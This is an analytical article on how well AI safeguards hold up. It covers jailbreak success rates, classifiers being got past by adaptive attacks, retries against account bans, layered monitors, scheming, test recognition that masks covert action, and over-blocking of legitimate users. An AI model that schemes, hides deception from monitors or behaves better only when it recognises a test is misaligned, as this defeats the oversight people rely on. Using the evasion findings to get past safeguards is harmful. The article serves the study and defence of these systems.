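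| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in each area |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in each area |

About 6 percent of the random jailbreaks were universal in at least one area against Grok 4.5, compared with 77 percent of the expert's, even though the model and its safeguards were the same. An attack success rate therefore provides very little information without a description of the attacks.

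The results count against the broad claim that safeguards are ineffective, since two of the four models withstood every attack on a list that easily defeated the other two. They support the narrower claim that the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro will not stop a moderately determined person with public techniques and a few hundred dollars. Timm and colleagues add that people stopped by one model could look for another that will help them, which would displace misuse rather than prevent it.

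A random search of 1,000 combinations of techniques found none that worked against Claude Fable 5, whose jailbreak became the subject of a public dispute in June 2026, but it could have missed many. The 67 techniques allow more than 100 million valid combinations. If three in every thousand worked, a random sample of 1,000 would still contain none about 5 percent of the time. The result is therefore just about compatible with 300,000 working jailbreaks of the same simple kind. It is even weaker evidence about adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues left out because running them at this scale would have cost too much.

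The automated grading is another weakness. When people checked 600 of the graded answers, they found that the graders had missed 23.6 percent of the real successes and counted 2.3 percent of the failures as successes. In biology, the graders missed a third of the successes. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would be scored as working on only two thirds of them, below the 75 percent bar. These errors may partly explain why random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models. They can't fully explain it, because ten of the expert's jailbreaks cleared the bar for biology against an older model, Grok 4.3.

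The dollar figures depend heavily on assumptions about the attacker. An attacker who screens each candidate on eight requests before testing it properly would spend a median of $393 per area on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while one who skips the screening would spend $3,300. Both figures assume the attacker has FAR.AI's software, which most criminals do not have. Timm and colleagues varied these assumptions and the ranking of the models never changed, so the figures are better for comparing models than for predicting what an attack would cost.

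### Hours of expert work

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how many hours its testers need to break an AI system's safeguards. The testers adapt their attacks to each system, and by the end of 2025 they had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they had tested, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. These jailbreaks extracted answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

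The institute also compared two leading models released six months apart, and the results are evidence against the claim that safeguards are futile. For the older model, an expert needed ten minutes to find and exploit a publicly known weakness that made it comply with requests about biological misuse. The newer one required a new jailbreak and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

How much protection the extra hours provide depends on who is attacking. Seven hours is less than a working day for a professional. The institute expects a novice to take far longer but gives no measurement. The comparison covers only two models, in one of the most heavily defended areas. Safeguards improved much less for some other systems and other kinds of misuse, where the testers sometimes got harmful answers simply by asking.

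Safeguards don't automatically improve as models become more capable. Across the models in a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The AI Security Institute attributes most of the difference between systems to how much effort companies put into their defences. A claim like "AI safeguards don't work" is therefore too broad to test, because the answer varies by company, type of request and month.

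The institute warns that a model's compliance with a harmful request may not indicate risk, because its own test of effort does not measure whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

### Anthropic's classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's classifiers have one of the longest public test records of any AI safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original system, which had one classifier for users' requests and another for the model's answers. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what to allow and block. Red teamers spent thousands of hours testing the system.

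Further testing found ways past the older system, so Anthropic replaced its request classifier with one that reads the answer together with the question. Red-teamers found two serious jailbreaks in 226,000 queries to the new version, less than half the rate for the older system. The one jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions took 100 hours to find, compared with an average of 27 hours for the four found in the older system.

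The counts are small enough that the difference could be due to chance. If the new design were no better than the old, testers would find about four serious jailbreaks in 226,000 queries on average, but they would still find two or fewer more than a fifth of the time. A version that uses less compute had a similar rate, with five in 569,000 queries, which makes luck a less likely explanation. The red-teamers also reported their own hours, and the questions and rewards changed between some of the tests.

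Cunningham and colleagues report that in more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, no attack on the final system got answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. The system was also less intrusive than the 2025 one. It flagged 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic, while the earlier system refused 0.38 percent and added 23 percent to computing costs.

The claim of "no universal jailbreak" is true here under a demanding definition, which excludes even a jailbreak that got full answers to seven of the eight questions. Red-teamers in the bounty programme also failed to find a universal jailbreak for the cheaper intermediate version, but experts outside the programme later found some, using automated tools and substantial effort. Whether a test finds a jailbreak therefore depends on the testers and their resources.

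Four months after that paper, Anthropic staff published a much less favorable result in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They attacked Anthropic's deployed classifiers with a powerful automated method that adapts to its target. Between 92 and 100 percent of the disguised requests got past the classifiers, depending on the model.

This is strong evidence that a well-resourced attacker can beat the classifier, and it is more credible because the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate the result. It is more limited as evidence about harm, because the test used 25 biology prompts and counted any exchange that the classifier let through, regardless of the model's answer. The test also measured the classifier alone, without the monitoring and account bans that could interrupt an attack of this kind while it repeatedly queries the live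 system in its search.

### When the jailbreak works and the answer is poor

Early evidence suggested that a jailbroken model performs worse than an unprotected one, although critics of safeguards often assume the two are equally good. In StrongREJECT, a set of tests that Alexandra Souly and colleagues published in 2024, models answered ordinary exam questions less well when the questions were phrased as jailbreaks.

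It is hard to measure this on dangerous questions, because few people can tell a good bomb design from a bad one. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round the problem by making models refuse harmless questions. They trained or instructed models to treat school mathematics, for instance, as forbidden, then jailbroke them and marked the answers. They defined the "jailbreak tax" as

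(accuracy without safeguards − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ accuracy without safeguards

where the second figure covers only the questions that the model stopped refusing. A model that would normally get 90 percent right and gets 45 percent right after a jailbreak has paid a tax of 50 percent.

Across eight attacks, the loss of accuracy in mathematics ranged from very little to 92 percent, even among attacks that were about equally good at stopping refusals. Counting only refusals would give a jailbreak that ruined the model's arithmetic as high a score as one that left it intact. Cunningham and colleagues found a similar spread with attacks on the 2025 classifiers. On a difficult multiple-choice science test, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2 percent normally, 49 percent under one attack and 32.3 percent under another. Guessing among the four options would give 25 percent.

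Recent, more capable models can lose little accuracy when jailbroken, so this is now weak evidence that jailbreaks rarely matter. Zhu and colleagues tried 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, on five tests of biological and scientific knowledge. The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 percent of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7 percent, and the automated attack that beat the classifiers reduced its accuracy by only 2 percent.

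Percentages can also mislead here, because a strong model that loses some ability may still be more dangerous than a weaker one that loses none. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 outscored an unjailbroken Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop relying on jailbreaks to degrade the most capable models.

Jailbreaks still reduce performance on some tasks. Performance fell more on tasks that need long reasoning than on recall of facts, and in preliminary experiments on a multi-step task, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced it by 40 percent on average. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of phrasing each question and kept the best result. This is the right way to estimate what a skilled attacker could get, but a novice who can't recognise the best answer will do worse.

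### Retries, bans and layers

A low success rate protects little if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt to get past a classifier has a 1 percent chance of success, a person who can make 500 attempts without losing their account will succeed at least once 99 percent of the time. If the company closes the account after 20 attempts, that chance falls to 18 percent. The classifier is equally good in both cases, so "it blocks 99 percent of attacks" and "people get through eventually" can both be true of it, and neither is enough to determine how much harm it prevents.

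At 20 attempts per account, the person needs 24 replacement accounts to make all 500. If a new account takes a minute to open, the bans add 24 minutes of work. If each one requires two days of work on false documents, they add 48 days.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent. If a model always answers 1 percent of harmful requests and always refuses the others, repeating a request 500 times gains nothing. Most systems fall between these two cases because their answers vary from one run to the next. Timm and colleagues allowed for this variation when they measured how models respond to harmful requests with no jailbreak. They sent each request ten times and counted the model as compliant if any of the ten answers qualified. If p is 1 percent and attempts are independent, someone who asks ten times has a 9.6 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so sending each request only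 once would understate that chance almost tenfold.

The formula also leaves out that an attacker can learn from each failure, which raises p over successive attempts. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it for every later request, so p stays close to 1 until the developer fixes the weakness.

Testing two safeguards separately doesn't show how many harmful requests will get past both. Suppose either safeguard can block a request, and each misses 10 percent of harmful requests. Out of 1,000 such requests, 100 get past the first safeguard. If the two fail independently, ten of those 100 also get past the second, and the pair misses 1 percent. If the same disguise works on both, all 100 get through and the pair misses 10 percent, the same as one safeguard alone. To find out which case applies, a tester has to run the second safeguard on the requests that the first one missed.

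There is some evidence that well-chosen layers fail differently. In Anthropic's newer system, one component reads the model's internal activity and another reads the text of the conversation. Cunningham and colleagues found that the two appear to pick up different signals, and that combining them can protect better than either alone. An attacker can still search for a prompt that fools both, so a low combined miss rate on old attacks may not hold for new ones.

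Two classifiers in sequence can catch fewer harmful exchanges than one. To save money, Cunningham and colleagues also built a version in which a cheap classifier checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a better one. A harmful exchange escapes if either classifier misses it. If each classifier independently missed 10 percent of harmful exchanges, 19 percent would escape, nearly twice as many as with one classifier. The cheap classifier must therefore miss very little, so they made it very sensitive, and it passed on about a tenth of all traffic.

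### From test results to expected harm

A developer still has to turn hours, success rates and bans into an estimate of harm. One way is to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. In Clymer and colleagues' example, specialists first write requests representative of what a misuser would need. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer scores each reply from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an unprotected model's). This produces a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests they have got the model to fulfil after a given time.

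Clymer and colleagues suggest testing account bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. The added time is based on a different group's estimate of how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account.

The total is the delay in the expected-harm formula. In an invented example, testers need three weeks to get the 50 answers that a project requires, and the developer would have banned them ten times in that period. Replacing an account takes two working days, so the bans add four weeks and the safeguards delay an attacker by seven weeks. A project that takes ten weeks with an unprotected assistant would then take seventeen.

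Suppose 40 people a year start such a project. Twenty would keep going for the ten weeks it takes with an unprotected assistant, but only six for the seventeen weeks it takes with a protected one. Each person who lasts long enough has a 5 percent chance of succeeding, and each success does $100 million of damage. Expected harm is then 20 × 0.05 × $100 million, or $100 million a year, with the unprotected assistant and $30 million with the protected one. If the project would take 30 weeks without any AI, and two people would last that long, expected harm without AI is $10 million a year. The protected assistant therefore adds $20 million a year, which the developer compares with the limit it set in advance.

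On this view, a new jailbreak changes an input to the calculation. If a published jailbreak removes the seven-week delay, expected harm returns to a rate of $100 million a year until the developer responds. Responding within a month, the example Clymer and colleagues use, would limit the extra harm to about $6 million, compared with $70 million if the developer took a year. That is why their hypothetical developer keeps red-teaming after release, pays for reports of jailbreaks and updates its models every 24 hours.

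The method also shows which assumptions a critic could challenge. The testers must be at least as capable as the novices they stand in for, the requests must match what a real project would need, and the model must behave in the test as it does in use. Bengio and colleagues report that the last assumption has become less reliable because models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Estimates of how many people would try, and how long they would persist, come largely from expert judgement. In the example, if twelve people rather than six would persist for seventeen weeks, the protected assistant adds $50 million a year instead of $20 million, even though the red-team results are the same.

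### What assessors find missing

Most companies don't publish anything this explicit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve AI companies' policies on managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

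The most relevant gap is in how companies define the amount of risk they would accept. Every company scored below 25 percent on this, and many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Without a stated limit, there is no way to judge whether an estimated $20 million in added harm is acceptable. Many policies also say only that the company "may consider" a major step such as pausing development. Several measure risk relative to what competitors do, so standards could fall across the whole industry without any company violating its policy.

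Low scores on this scale don't show that the safeguards are weak, because Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Their criteria are also demanding for such a young industry. But a company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve companies would score 54 percent, three times the median, so unsolved science doesn't fully explain the low scores.

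Outsiders have trouble checking companies' accounts of their own tests. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that public information rarely includes the exact conditions of a test or shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Even when a company opens its systems to outside testers, it can influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. These problems apply to Anthropic's figures for its own classifiers, whether favourable or not. Brundage and colleagues propose independent audits with access to confidential material, graded on four levels of assurance. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

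They also want audit findings to include an expiry condition, because a change to the model or the software around it can make a correct finding misleading within days or weeks. Red-team results can also go out of date. FAR.AI's results of zero for Claude Fable 5 and 63 for Grok 4.5 describe the versions its testers reached in the week of 13 July 2026. Since then, SpaceXAI could have fixed many of the weaknesses in Grok 4.5, and an attacker could have found a new one in Fable 5.

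## Controlled experiments on the effects of safeguards

Controlled experiments can show what somebody could do with a model's answers and whether a safeguard changed anything else, which red-team tests don't show. In a controlled experiment, researchers treat two groups the same way except for one thing and compare the results. Critics and defenders of safeguards both cite such experiments, but the comparison tested is often slightly different from the one they are arguing about.

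### A biology trial with 153 novices

A safeguard against biological misuse can prevent only the harm that an unprotected model would add. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much AI models help beginners in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

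For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without a teacher on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

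The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it, a gap slightly too small to be statistically significant. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger and significant, at 79.7 percent against 62.5 percent. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish.

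Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI making success about a quarter less likely or more than twice as likely.

This is good evidence for critics who say that mid-2025 models gave novices little help. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8 percent of people would finish without AI and 40.4 percent with it, but the results were nowhere near those figures. The trial doesn't show that safeguards on those models were needless, however, because with so few successes it would have detected a true doubling of the odds of finishing the core tasks only about 36 percent of the time.

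A modest gain can also matter when each success is very destructive. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 novices a year attempt an attack, five would succeed using the internet alone, and each success does $100 million of damage. If the ratio for a single task held for the whole project, AI would raise the number of successes to seven at the central estimate, adding $200 million of damage a year, and to about 13 at the top of the interval, adding about $800 million. At the bottom of the interval, AI would slightly reduce the damage.

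The result also applies specifically to novices. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model, and people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to notice a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. A trained biologist might get much more out of the same model.

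Later models could also change the result. In the DNA task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and reagents, and a model that didn't make these mistakes would remove one of the main obstacles. A claim about the models of late 2026 therefore needs a new trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Earlier laboratory studies had ten participants or fewer, so no study of similar size has replicated theirs.

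The trial compared two of the three situations that Clymer and colleagues distinguish, having no assistant and having an assistant with its classifiers off. Nobody used a fully protected model, so the trial helps to estimate the most that a classifier could prevent among novices, but not how much of that a real classifier does prevent. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

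### Filtering what a model learns

Developers can also remove dangerous or offensive material from the text used to train a model. Two experiments from 2025 seem to have conflicting results on whether this helps.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, varying only the training text. One model learned from unfiltered text. For the most strictly filtered model, they removed every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, or 8 to 9 percent of all documents. They then tested the models on proxy questions for dangerous knowledge. On the harder version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general knowledge was not noticeably worse.

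The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on relevant scientific text. Safeguards added to a finished model usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training, but the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps, which covered about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not a large amount, and their attack took only about 17 hours on two processors. They expect an attacker's main expense to be the training text, since their dataset and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make. The filtered models could also answer questions when given the relevant passage. An additional safeguard prevented this, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied text. However, a person who can already find the right passage may gain little from a model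 that repeats it.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained the filtered models on documents with deliberately false biology, hoping to confuse them further, but this often raised the models' scores instead. They suspect that the documents helped the models guess the answers to multiple-choice questions. If so, the models hadn't learned anything dangerous.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the unwanted material was toxic language. Li and colleagues trained models on a fixed amount of clean text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content. These posts made up between 0 and 25 percent of the total. The model trained without 4chan posts stands in for a filtered one, although the experiment involved no filtering. The researchers then applied several standard corrections and scored the toxicity of each model's output from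 0 to 100.

| Correction | Clean text only | 10 percent toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

"Steering" means adjusting the model's internal activity as it generates text. The model trained only on clean text was less toxic without any correction, as a supporter of filtering would expect, but more toxic after each correction in the table. Li and colleagues think that when a model has seen few examples of toxic language, its representation of that language overlaps with those of unrelated concepts, so a correction can't target it precisely.

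Companies routinely correct their models before release, so the corrected scores are closer to what users would see. The model trained on toxic text got the lowest score under strong steering, but that steering damaged its general language ability more than the clean model's. Li and colleagues also tried to jailbreak both models after strong steering. They succeeded on 46 percent of 200 harmful requests with the clean model and 38.5 percent with the other, a difference of 15 requests that could be due to chance.

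O'Brien and colleagues offer a hypothesis to explain the disagreement. Precise scientific facts appear in a small share of documents, and a model that has never read them can't easily work them out. Being abusive takes no special knowledge, and a model may need examples of abuse to learn to avoid it. They tested models that other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. These models did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones, which fits the hypothesis.

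The experiments also differed in what they tested. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether an attacker could restore a capability, while Li and colleagues tested whether a developer could suppress a tendency. The toxicity result is therefore weak evidence against filtering weapons research, and the biology result is weak evidence for removing all abusive language. Both studies used small models, with 6.9 billion and 1 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for commercial models.

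### Training a model not to deceive

Some safeguards are meant to stop a model from causing harm on its own initiative, for example by "scheming", which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried to train scheming out of versions of two models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes how they taught the models to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting.

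*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* measured covert actions, which OpenAI defines as "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information". Across 26 tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13.0 percent to 0.4 percent after the extra training. That training started from the models already on sale, according to *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk about the study, so the control is a close match because it is the same model without the extra training.

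The comparison still has a weakness that a drug trial doesn't, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test and does so 20 percent of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 35 percent of the tests, its measured rate is 0.65 × 20 percent, or 13 percent. If training does nothing except raise recognition to 98 percent, the measured rate falls to 0.02 × 20 percent, or 0.4 percent, even though the model would act covertly as often as before in real use.

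The true effect could lie anywhere between this extreme and the full thirtyfold improvement. To narrow the range, researchers can estimate how often the model recognises a test before and after training, and compare the rates of covert action when it apparently doesn't. They can also make the tests harder to distinguish from real work.

This weakness alone does not show that the training backfired. In the example, the training neither helps nor does harm. It would do harm if the developer trusted the 0.4 percent figure and relaxed its monitoring, or if the training made the remaining deception harder to detect. More generally, penalising a model for behaviour that a monitor detects can teach the model to hide that behaviour rather than stop it.

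### A reported backfire in Japanese

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports an experiment in which a safety measure made things worse. Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, simulated groups of ten AI characters living in a closed residence under an authority figure. Over 15 rounds, scripted events put growing pressure on the characters to go along with sexual coercion and to exclude anyone who resisted. All the characters ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model.

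The safeguard was an instruction to refuse harmful activities and protect vulnerable people. Fukui gave it to none, two, five, eight or all ten of the characters, and ran each version 15 times in English and 15 times in Japanese. The main outcome was a "collective pathology index":

index = z(private thoughts) + z(sexual terms) − z(protective terms)

Each z is the standardised share of messages that contain the item. In English, the index was 1.84 standard deviations lower when every character had the instruction than when none did. In Japanese, it was 0.77 standard deviations higher, with a 95 percent interval from 0.06 to 1.92. Fukui calls this "alignment backfire".

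The paper is inconsistent in three places. The abstract refers to four preregistered studies, meaning Fukui registered the plans in advance, but the methods section describes the study that found the backfire as exploratory. None of the four hypotheses from that study's pilot held up, and the reversal between languages was a surprise. The method the paper describes for standardising scores would make every group's average zero, but the reported averages are not zero. The paper also states that English-speaking characters with the instruction consistently scored lower than those without it, but in the evenly split groups they scored higher (0.902 against 0.131).

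Attempts to repeat the result had mixed outcomes. A second study tested the same Llama model in 16 languages. The index rose in eight, including Japanese, and fell in the other eight. But across the eight where it rose, the overall effect of the instruction was small and not statistically significant. In a further study, Fukui tested two other models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B. In Japanese, the index fell slightly in both, but neither change was statistically significant.

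These failures to replicate are also weak evidence. Fukui ran each condition only ten times, and the instruction didn't reliably make either model use more protective language, so it may have had little effect on them. Fukui concludes that the evidence supports a Japanese backfire only for Llama. He also acknowledges a simpler explanation for the backfire, that the instruction was always in English and may therefore have worked badly in a Japanese conversation.

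The larger problem is that the index may not measure harm. It counts keywords and punctuation in a script where nobody can get hurt. In the 16-language study, the split between the two groups of languages came entirely from private thoughts, which the program identified by parentheses or asterisks. A character who privately thinks "I want no part of this" raises the index as much as one who thinks about joining in.

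Other measures from the Japanese simulations improved with the instruction. The characters used protective language more often, and the share who refused to go along in round 14 rose from 52 to 74 percent. Fukui replies that these refusals were mostly vague appeals to harmony, such as urging everyone to protect each other, which don't confront the person responsible. That may be a weakness, but the instruction didn't cause it, because about 89 percent of the protective language in Japanese took this form with or without the instruction.

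Fukui also reports a "dissociation index", which rose in 15 of the 16 languages as more characters received the instruction. The index adds private thoughts and protective terms and subtracts sexual terms. An instruction that worked as intended, by producing more protective language and less sexual content, would also raise the index, so the rise is not by itself evidence that anything went wrong.

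A more convincing test would present the instruction in the language of the conversation and give the characters a decision with a countable result, such as whether to carry out an order that injures someone. The study doesn't establish that safeguards increase harm in Japanese, but it gives developers a reason to test safeguards in every language they support.

### Whether people catch an AI system's mistakes

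Many organisations rely on a person to notice when an AI system is wrong, and both NIST's risk framework and the EU's AI Act call for human oversight. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), researchers describe their own experiment on how well this works in a hospital setting. In the experiment, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10.

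The participants worked with no AI, an AI prediction of the chance that the patient would need emergency attention, AI notes that highlighted relevant data, or both the prediction and the notes. When the predictions were most accurate, participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53 to 67 percent better than they did without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96 to 120 percent worse. A fall of more than 100 percent means they were more concerned about patients who were not emergencies than about those who were. Adding the notes to the predictions made no significant difference, so showing participants the relevant data did not protect them from a bad prediction.

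Whether such a tool helps on average depends on how often it misleads. At the middle of each range, a good prediction brings a gain of 60 percent and a bad one a loss of 108 percent. If every prediction were either good or bad, and all errors were equally harmful, the losses would cancel the gains once 36 percent of predictions were bad. In practice, missing an emergency does far more harm than worrying about a healthy patient, so a hospital might reject a tool that misleads much less often than that. The researchers point out that an average can hide these rare, severe failures.

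The experiment shows that bad AI advice can impair the judgement of the person checking it. It doesn't show that human review is useless, because its control group was nurses working without AI. To evaluate review as a safeguard, researchers would have to compare the AI tool acting alone with the same tool under human review. A nurse who catches only one mistake in ten still prevents some harm. Review would backfire if, for example, a hospital adopted a tool only because nurses would check its advice, and the mistakes they missed did more harm than the tool prevented.

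The researchers say they have seen the same pattern in their other tests since 2020. They developed the testing method and are building software for it, so a replication by an independent group would be stronger evidence. Most of the participants were students rating past cases on a scale, with no patient present and no colleague to consult.

Asking reviewers whether they would notice a mistake is not a good substitute for an experiment. According to the same article, software developers in a study by METR, an AI research nonprofit, took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20 percent faster.

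### Labels and the content that has none

Labels on AI-generated content could also mislead people about content that has no label. If a website labels only some of its fake pictures, visitors may assume that any picture without a label is real. Researchers have called this the implied truth effect since 2020, and an experiment can directly test whether labels backfire in this way.

In an invented example, 1,000 people each see a different fake picture, and without any labels 40 percent of them, or 400 people, are fooled. The website then labels 300 of the pictures, and only 20 percent of the people who see those, or 60 people, are fooled. The missing labels may make people trust the other 700 pictures more. If the share fooled by those pictures rises from 40 to 45 percent, or 315 people, the total is 375 and the labels still help a little. If it rises to 50 percent, the total is 410 and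 the labels have backfired.

The result depends heavily on how many fakes the website finds. If it labelled 600 of the 1,000 pictures, trust in the other 400 would have to rise from 40 to 70 percent before the labels did more harm than good. A critic who shows that the effect exists therefore also needs to show how large it is and what share of fakes goes unlabelled. Trust in genuine pictures might also rise, which would be a benefit of the labels.

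An experiment on labels needs a control group that sees no labels at all. If researchers only compared labelled and unlabelled fakes on the same website, in the case where the labels backfire, they would find that 20 percent of people believed the labelled pictures and 50 percent believed the unlabelled ones. The labels would appear to cut belief by 30 percentage points, even though they had raised the number of people fooled from 400 to 410.

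## False alarms and legitimate users who are blocked

Every safeguard that blocks requests will sometimes block people who have good reasons for asking. In the account of benefits and costs, that loss is L × f × v, where L is the number of legitimate uses, f is the share that the safeguard wrongly blocks, and v is the value lost per block. Critics usually quote only f, which can be tiny across all of a model's users but close to 100 percent for one profession. The value lost per block also varies, from a few seconds for a curious student to an afternoon for a technician with an intruder in her network.

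### Where developers set the threshold

A classifier typically scores each exchange for how likely it is to be harmful, and blocks those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more legitimate requests. The invented figures below illustrate this for 1,000 harmful requests and 1 million legitimate ones.

| Block everything that scores above | Harmful requests stopped | Legitimate requests blocked | Extra legitimate requests blocked per extra harmful one stopped |
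|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 700 | 100 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 900 | 1,000 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 990 | 20,000 | 211 |

Each step wrongly blocks more people per misuse stopped than the one before, because the harmful requests that remain look more like ordinary ones. Whether the last step, from a threshold of 50 to 20, is worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents and how much the wrongful blocks cost. In the earlier example, each successful misuse did $100,000 of harm, half of the people stopped got the same result elsewhere, and a wrongful block cost $50. Stopping one more attempt then prevents $50,000 of harm on average, which would justify up to 1,000 wrongful blocks, so lowering the threshold to 20 is worthwhile. If 99 percent of the people stopped went elsewhere, stopping one more attempt would prevent only $1,000 of harm, which would justify only 20 wrongful blocks, and the developer should keep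 the threshold at 50.

A developer can reduce false alarms by raising the classifier's threshold for blocking, which lets more misuse through, or by building a better classifier, which blocks fewer legitimate requests while catching the same amount of misuse. A critic who objects to false alarms may be asking for either change.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company set Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this band a "safety margin" and made it much wider than for any earlier model so that fewer harmful requests get through. The margin also limits the harm from weak jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier reaches requests that would have done little harm anyway.

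In a follow-up post, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to "known good actors" |
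| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow |

When the classifier blocks a researcher who is scanning a public website, it is working as intended, so her objection has to be that the margin is too wide. Anthropic would count blocking a colleague who is debugging a payroll program as a false positive, though the same margin is probably the cause. Some requests fit two categories. For example, analysing the log of a break-in is benign, but the log may consist largely of commands that the first two categories cover.

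### Ninety real alarms and 10,000 false ones

When misuse is rare, most alarms are false even if the classifier is accurate. Suppose a company monitors 10 million sessions, 100 of them malicious. Its classifier detects 90 percent of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. It flags 90 malicious sessions and about 10,000 innocent ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 0.9 percent.

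More than 99 percent of the flags are wrong, but one in 112 flagged sessions is malicious, compared with one in 100,000 sessions overall. To find 90 malicious sessions, staff who picked sessions at random would have to read about 9 million, which would take 750,000 hours at five minutes each. Reading the flagged sessions finds the same number in about 840 hours.

Now suppose a second, independent check examines only the flagged sessions, detects 90 percent of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the innocent ones. That leaves 81 malicious sessions and about 100 innocent ones, so nearly half of the remaining flags are correct, and staff can read all of them in 15 hours. But the second check misses nine malicious sessions that the first one flagged, which brings the total missed to 19 out of 100.

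The harm from false flags depends on what the company does with them. If it closed every account that the first check flagged, it would ban about 111 innocent users for each malicious one. If it closed only the accounts that the second check also flagged, it would ban slightly more than one innocent user for each malicious one. If it banned nobody until a person had read the session, most of the innocent users would lose only some privacy. A critic who quotes a low precision figure therefore also needs to say what the company does after a flag.

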